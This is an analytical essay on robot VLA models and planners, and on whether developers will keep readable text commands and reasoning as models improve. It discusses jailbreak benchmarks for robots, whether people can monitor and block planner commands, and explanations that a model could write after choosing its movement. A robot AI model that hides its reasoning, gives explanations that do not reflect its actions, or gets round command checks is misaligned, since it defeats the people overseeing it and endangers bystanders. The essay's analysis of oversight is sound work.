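Developers will probably keep the written commands that a planner sends to a VLA. They have weaker reasons to keep the reasoning text that a VLA writes for itself, because training on such text can preserve much of its benefit without the delay of writing it. Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind kept a readable step in their 2026 systems. NVIDIA and Figure have built models in which a VLM passes vectors rather than text to the controller.

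### What developers released in 2025 and 2026

Physical Intelligence kept written subtasks in π0.7, its April 2026 model, and added subgoal images and ratings of its training recordings. Ai, Amin and colleagues explain in *π0.7* that text such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. A second model therefore generates the subgoal images, which show what each camera should see once the step is done. The ratings describe how fast and how well the robot did in each recording, and whether it made a mistake. With these ratings, the team can train on failed attempts without teaching the model to fail, because an operator can request a fast, high-quality attempt at deployment.

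During training, the team randomly left out each of these inputs, so π0.7 can work with any subset of them. A person can supply the subtasks, a planner with the same architecture can write them, or the robot can run without them. Physical Intelligence could stop using subtask text without retraining the model if the other inputs turn out to be enough.

The extra inputs also make the subtask a less complete guide to what the robot will do. In π0.5, the action stage received no language except the subtask. In π0.7, it can also receive the user's overall instruction, the ratings and the subgoal images. If a person changes the subtask from "pick up the knife" to "pick up the spoon", but the robot keeps a subgoal image that shows the knife in its gripper, the two inputs conflict and the model might follow either. Generating a new image from the corrected text would remove the conflict, and a person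 could check the image as well as the words.

Google DeepMind kept a separate planner in both of its 2026 releases. In July, it paired its Gemini Robotics 2 VLA with the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that this pairing lets robots carry out multi-step tasks, correct themselves when a step fails and handle new situations.

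It is unclear whether the VLA still writes its own reasoning text. The previous version, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, could output both text and actions. Parada writes that the new system lets robots "reason through every movement", but doesn't specify whether the VLA does this in words. Google also offers a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists actions as the only output. The first version also output only actions, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), so the company didn't remove text from this smaller model.

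Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. On its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind describes a VLA still paired with a separate reasoning model, and advertises that the system can explain its approach while it acts. A model could write such an explanation after choosing the movement, so the feature isn't evidence that the explanation guides the arm.

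Kadam and Parsa describe GR00T N1, NVIDIA's 2025 model for humanoids, as a slow VLM that passes internal vectors to a fast action module. The two parts are trained together, and no text passes between them. Figure's original Helix, another 2025 humanoid model, also passes a vector from a VLM to a fast controller, although Hu and colleagues list it with systems that use language planners. This design lets a slow VLM guide a robot that needs new movements many times a second, but a person can't read or edit what the VLM passes on.

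None of these releases clearly shows a developer removing reasoning text from a model that used to write it. NVIDIA and Figure chose vectors instead of text from the start, so their designs are weak evidence that more training makes text unnecessary.

### Better movements can make planning more valuable

Planners have helped most on long tasks, and better control of the arm won't necessarily change that. Suppose a robot completes each of n moves with probability q, and attempts the right moves in the right order with probability c. Its success rate is

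c · qⁿ

In Hu and colleagues' simulations, the naive hierarchy raised success on long tasks by 15 points. Their results imply that c was about 0.56 for the VLA alone and about 0.89 with the hierarchy. If the VLA never failed a move, the same planner would add about 33 points, because movement errors would no longer spoil correctly planned attempts.

This calculation assumes that a VLA can get better at moving without getting better at following long instructions. Hu and colleagues make the same assumption in an experiment where they replaced the VLA with a scripted program that used the simulator's own data to carry out short commands almost without error. With the full planning system, the robot succeeded on about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks. Removing the text description of the scene, removing the planner's memory, or switching to the naive hierarchy could cut success to nearly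 zero. Hu and colleagues conclude that planner design will still matter as VLAs improve.

The size of that drop probably depends on how the scripted controller handles language. It acted only when it could extract verbs and nouns that the team had selected in advance. If a planner wrote "grab the yellow fruit" but the selected noun was "banana", the robot would stand still, whereas a real VLA might pick up the banana anyway. With the real VLA, the naive hierarchy completed 41% of long tasks in the main study. The two sets of tasks may differ, but the scripted controller seems better than a VLA at moving and worse at interpreting commands, which makes it an odd stand-in for a future VLA.

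Every version in the experiment also used a planner, so the results can't show how well a better VLA would perform without one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchical systems would be "almost meaningless" with a perfect VLA, since it could carry out any task directly. They think it more realistic to expect VLAs that are reliable on short commands but not on long or indirect ones.

Two of the reasons for using a separate planner could become weaker. VLAs train mostly on short recordings, which are easy to collect, but developers can collect longer ones. Training a VLM on robot actions also often damages its ability to reason. Developers can protect it with knowledge insulation, a method used in π0.7 that stops the action expert's training from changing the backbone. A single network might then be able to plan for itself. It could still write its plan down, as π0.5 does, so these changes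 weaken the case for a second network more than the case for a readable step.

### Upgrading the planner and teaching the robot

A developer can replace a planner that communicates in text without retraining the VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) compares Google's new planner with its predecessor, ER 1.6, in three settings: a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a person operating the robot remotely. ER 2 did better in all three. The third setting is the most informative about planning because a person can carry out almost any sensible command.

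The robot planner ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card, 2026). Robot planners therefore benefit from money that developers spend on AI for other purposes. GR00T N1 also starts from a general VLM, but its action module has learned to use that VLM's vectors, so switching to a new VLM would probably require retraining both parts.

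There is still plenty to upgrade. In one test, ER 2 had to sort video frames into five levels of progress towards finishing a task. It chose the right level only 57.4% of the time, though this was better than the other models Hansen and Xu tested. Many of its errors may be between neighbouring levels, so they wouldn't all make the planner move on too early. A new planner also has to learn which commands its VLA can follow, as GPT-4's poor results with π0.5 showed.

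Text also lets people teach a robot by talking to it. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 step by step through a task that was new to the robot, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They can then use the recorded coaching to train a planner that gives the VLA the same kind of instructions without a person. The coach needs to know only what should happen next, not how to operate the arms. If the planner sent the VLA a vector instead of text, the developer would need another way to turn the coach's words into training data.

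A readable step can also be a drawing. Kadam and Parsa describe HAMSTER, in which a planner predicts the gripper's path through the image and a separate controller follows it. Such paths are easy to label, so the developer can train the planner on inexpensive data from outside the robot's own setting. MolmoAct, another model in their survey, outputs a path that a person can edit before it generates the actions. If drawings specify movements better than sentences do, developers might replace the text with drawings, which people could still check.

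### General models operating robots

A general-purpose AI model can also operate a robot directly. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark with four tracks: following instructions, spatial reasoning, manipulation, and robustness to changes such as a moved camera.

At each turn, the model receives camera images, the robot's state and a short history. It writes an objective, proposes target positions and gripper commands, and describes what the cameras should show afterwards. A control program, Agent2Act, checks whether the robot can physically make the movement and, if so, carries it out. Otherwise, it returns the reasons for rejecting the movement, and the model tries again. The model writes the objective and target positions before the robot moves, so a person or program could check them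 first.

The benchmark awards partial credit for completed steps within a task. The scores below, in per cent, include trained policies from its public leaderboard:

| Model | Type | Instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Trained policy | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Trained policy | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
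| Claude Opus 5.5 | General model | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General model | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General model | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| DM0.5 | Trained policy | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General model | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | Trained policy | 81.7 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 68.0 | 65.0 |

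Three of the four general models beat every listed policy on instructions and spatial reasoning. On manipulation, all four were at least 16 points behind every policy. They all scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. The overall score is a plain average of the four tracks, so the near-tie at the top would be of little use to a customer who mainly needs difficult manipulation.

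The comparison isn't tightly controlled. The policies were run with their own training and execution settings, and each general model attempted each case only once. Huang and colleagues also didn't test the general models with reasoning switched off, so the scores don't measure how much reasoning before each movement helped.

The results favour having a general model choose the steps and a VLA carry them out. Huang and colleagues name cost and slow responses as the main practical obstacles to direct control. They had to run Gemini 4 Argon at medium reasoning effort because it responded too slowly at high effort for a large set of tests. A planner needs to respond only once per subtask, so the same delay matters less.

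They also cite an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra reviewed and corrected movements proposed by π0.5. In that setup, the VLA doesn't need to write reasoning text for the general model, which can check the proposed movements directly.

Even with a planner, people may see only part of the reasoning. Hu and colleagues told their planner to think step by step internally and output a single command. A person who read "put the banana in the bowl" could block the command but wouldn't know why the planner chose the banana. As general models take over more of the planning, commands are likely to stay readable because the VLA needs them, but people will see the reasoning behind them only if the developer exposes it.

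### Why a VLA might stop writing text

The case against text inside the VLA is stronger. Lu and colleagues' masked policy kept most of the gain without writing any text before acting. If a VLA does need intermediate reasoning, it can reason faster in vectors than in text.

Better visual memory could also replace some written notes. π0.7 has a video encoder that compresses earlier camera frames into a fixed number of tokens, so a longer history doesn't lengthen the input to the backbone. Kadam and Parsa caution that policies trained on long histories can rely on cues that correlate with the correct action but don't cause it. A written note such as "pressed twice" avoids most of that problem if it is true.

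Many tasks may not need either kind of memory. When Hu and colleagues gave their planner one, three or five past steps, or the whole episode, success on long tasks stayed between 58% and 60%. Everything the robot needed was visible on the table. A task where the robot has to remember which cupboards it has already searched would test memory better.

A VLA trained on more robot data could also learn to handle situations that it now has to reason through. Kadam and Parsa report that one model, LingBot-VLA, improved steadily as its robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. If text has an advantage with unfamiliar objects because the network hasn't learned to deal with them, a broad enough dataset should shrink that advantage.

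### Does the benefit shrink with scale?

A developer who cares only about performance should have a VLA write reasoning text before acting if this beats only training it on such text by enough to justify the delay. To find out whether this advantage shrinks with scale, researchers would have to train both versions at several sizes and on several amounts of data. None of the main studies of reasoning text does this. Lu and colleagues come closest to measuring the advantage itself, but they use small models of similar size and don't systematically vary the amount of data.

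Some narrower results suggest that reasoning helps less as models improve. In the Xiaomi team's VLABench tests, reasoning eliminated 3% to 5% of failures in a model pretrained on robot recordings, compared with about 10% in one without that pretraining. Both models failed most of the time, so a lack of room for improvement is unlikely to explain the smaller gain. The baseline was not trained on reasoning text, so these figures include the benefits of both training on that text and writing it.

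Hu and colleagues' planners show a similar pattern. On indirectly worded tasks, thinking cut failures by 40% with the smallest Gemini planner and by 3% with the next size up. On long tasks, it cut them by 18% and 10% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. A larger planner may therefore need less thinking to choose a command, but the VLA received a written command in every case. The Li Auto model also fits the pattern because its text stopped helping after more training, though better labels removed most of the harm.

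The trend may not continue, partly because developers tend to give better robots harder tasks, which a fixed benchmark can't capture. Google already says ER 2 can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Written reasoning may stop helping a robot put one banana in a bowl but become more useful for cleaning a kitchen.

The other reason is how developers now collect data. Large datasets mix good and bad attempts and different ways of doing the same task. Ai and colleagues explain that a model trained on this mixture without enough labels tends to average the different behaviours, which produces poor movements. They found that more diverse data improved π0.7 when training included detailed prompts. Descriptions could therefore become more valuable as datasets grow. But the prompts combine text with images and ratings, and the model reads them as input, so the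 result doesn't show whether it has to write anything itself.

### Is safety a reason to keep the text anyway?

Developers can prevent some accidents without reasoning text. A low-level controller can keep the arm from hitting a table or pressing too hard by checking the movement itself. Text is more useful when a smooth, collision-free movement would still be a bad idea, such as handing a knife to a child. Google's term for avoiding such actions is semantic safety. In the On-Device 2 model card, Google DeepMind recommends connecting VLAs to a reasoning model for semantic safety and using separate controllers for collisions, balance and force.

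Google introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 to test planners in this role. The benchmark measures whether a planner refuses to make unsafe tool calls, the structured requests it uses to operate a VLA or another part of the robot. It also measures whether the planner can judge if a task is possible and ask a person for help when unsure. Hansen and Xu add that the planner must enforce safety rules and monitor the robot's surroundings.

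This gives developers a reason to keep a planner, because a VLA that outputs only joint movements makes no tool calls for anyone to refuse. It doesn't give them a reason to keep reasoning text in the VLA. In the same On-Device 2 card, Google counts the lack of text output as a safety advantage because the model can't generate harmful text, though this has little to do with whether the arm hurts someone.

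A VLA can deviate from a safe command, so a benchmark for the whole system would have to score the arm's actions as well as the planner's refusals.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and restarted it once the area was clear. Yet Google DeepMind prohibits customers from using ER 2 for safety-critical work, including in settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A customer can treat the planner as an extra layer of protection, but would need other equipment to guarantee that the robot stops. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* similarly compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

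Whether the protection justifies slower or less capable robots depends on how often it works. Let p be the chance per task that the robot is about to do something harmful, e the share of those cases in which someone or something stops it because of the text, and H the cost of the harm. The expected benefit per task is

p · e · H

Suppose a robot would cause $1 million of harm once in 100,000 tasks, and checking the text prevents half of those cases. The check is then worth $5 per task. If it adds a minute and the robot's time costs $30 an hour, the delay costs 50 cents, so the developer should keep the check. If the check prevents only one in 50 of those cases, perhaps because the robot's movements often don't follow the text, it is worth 20 cents per task, which is less than the delay costs.

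The developer may not bear all the harm from an accident, either. A person hit by a robot arm suffers the injury no matter who pays compensation. Developers who count only their own losses will tend to remove checks that are worth keeping for everyone else's sake, unless customers, insurers or the law make them pay for the harm to others.

There is little public evidence that customers demand readable reasoning. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 96% success rate for a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz that involved Gemini Robotics 2.5. A factory also needs to know what went wrong in the other 4%. A log of the planner's written commands would help engineers tell whether the planner chose the wrong part or the arm dropped the right one, without any reasoning text from the VLA.

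Readable commands also help defend against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model ignore its safety rules. On 10 November 2026, Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark of such attacks on robots. EconoTimes reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them. If an attack gets past the planner's own refusals, a separate program that reads the command could still stop "pick up the knife". If the planner sent a vector instead, that program would have to wait for the proposed movement and infer the robot's goal from it.

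The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, comes closer to requiring readable plans. Under its ergonomics requirements, manufacturers must, where relevant, design machines with some autonomy and self-evolving behaviour to communicate their planned actions to operators in a way the operators can understand, for instance what the machine is going to do and why. A planner's commands would be a natural way to show what the machine is going to do. But the requirement doesn't cover how the model chooses its movements, so a manufacturer might be able to comply with an explanation written after the model has chosen its action, as long as operators see it before the robot moves.
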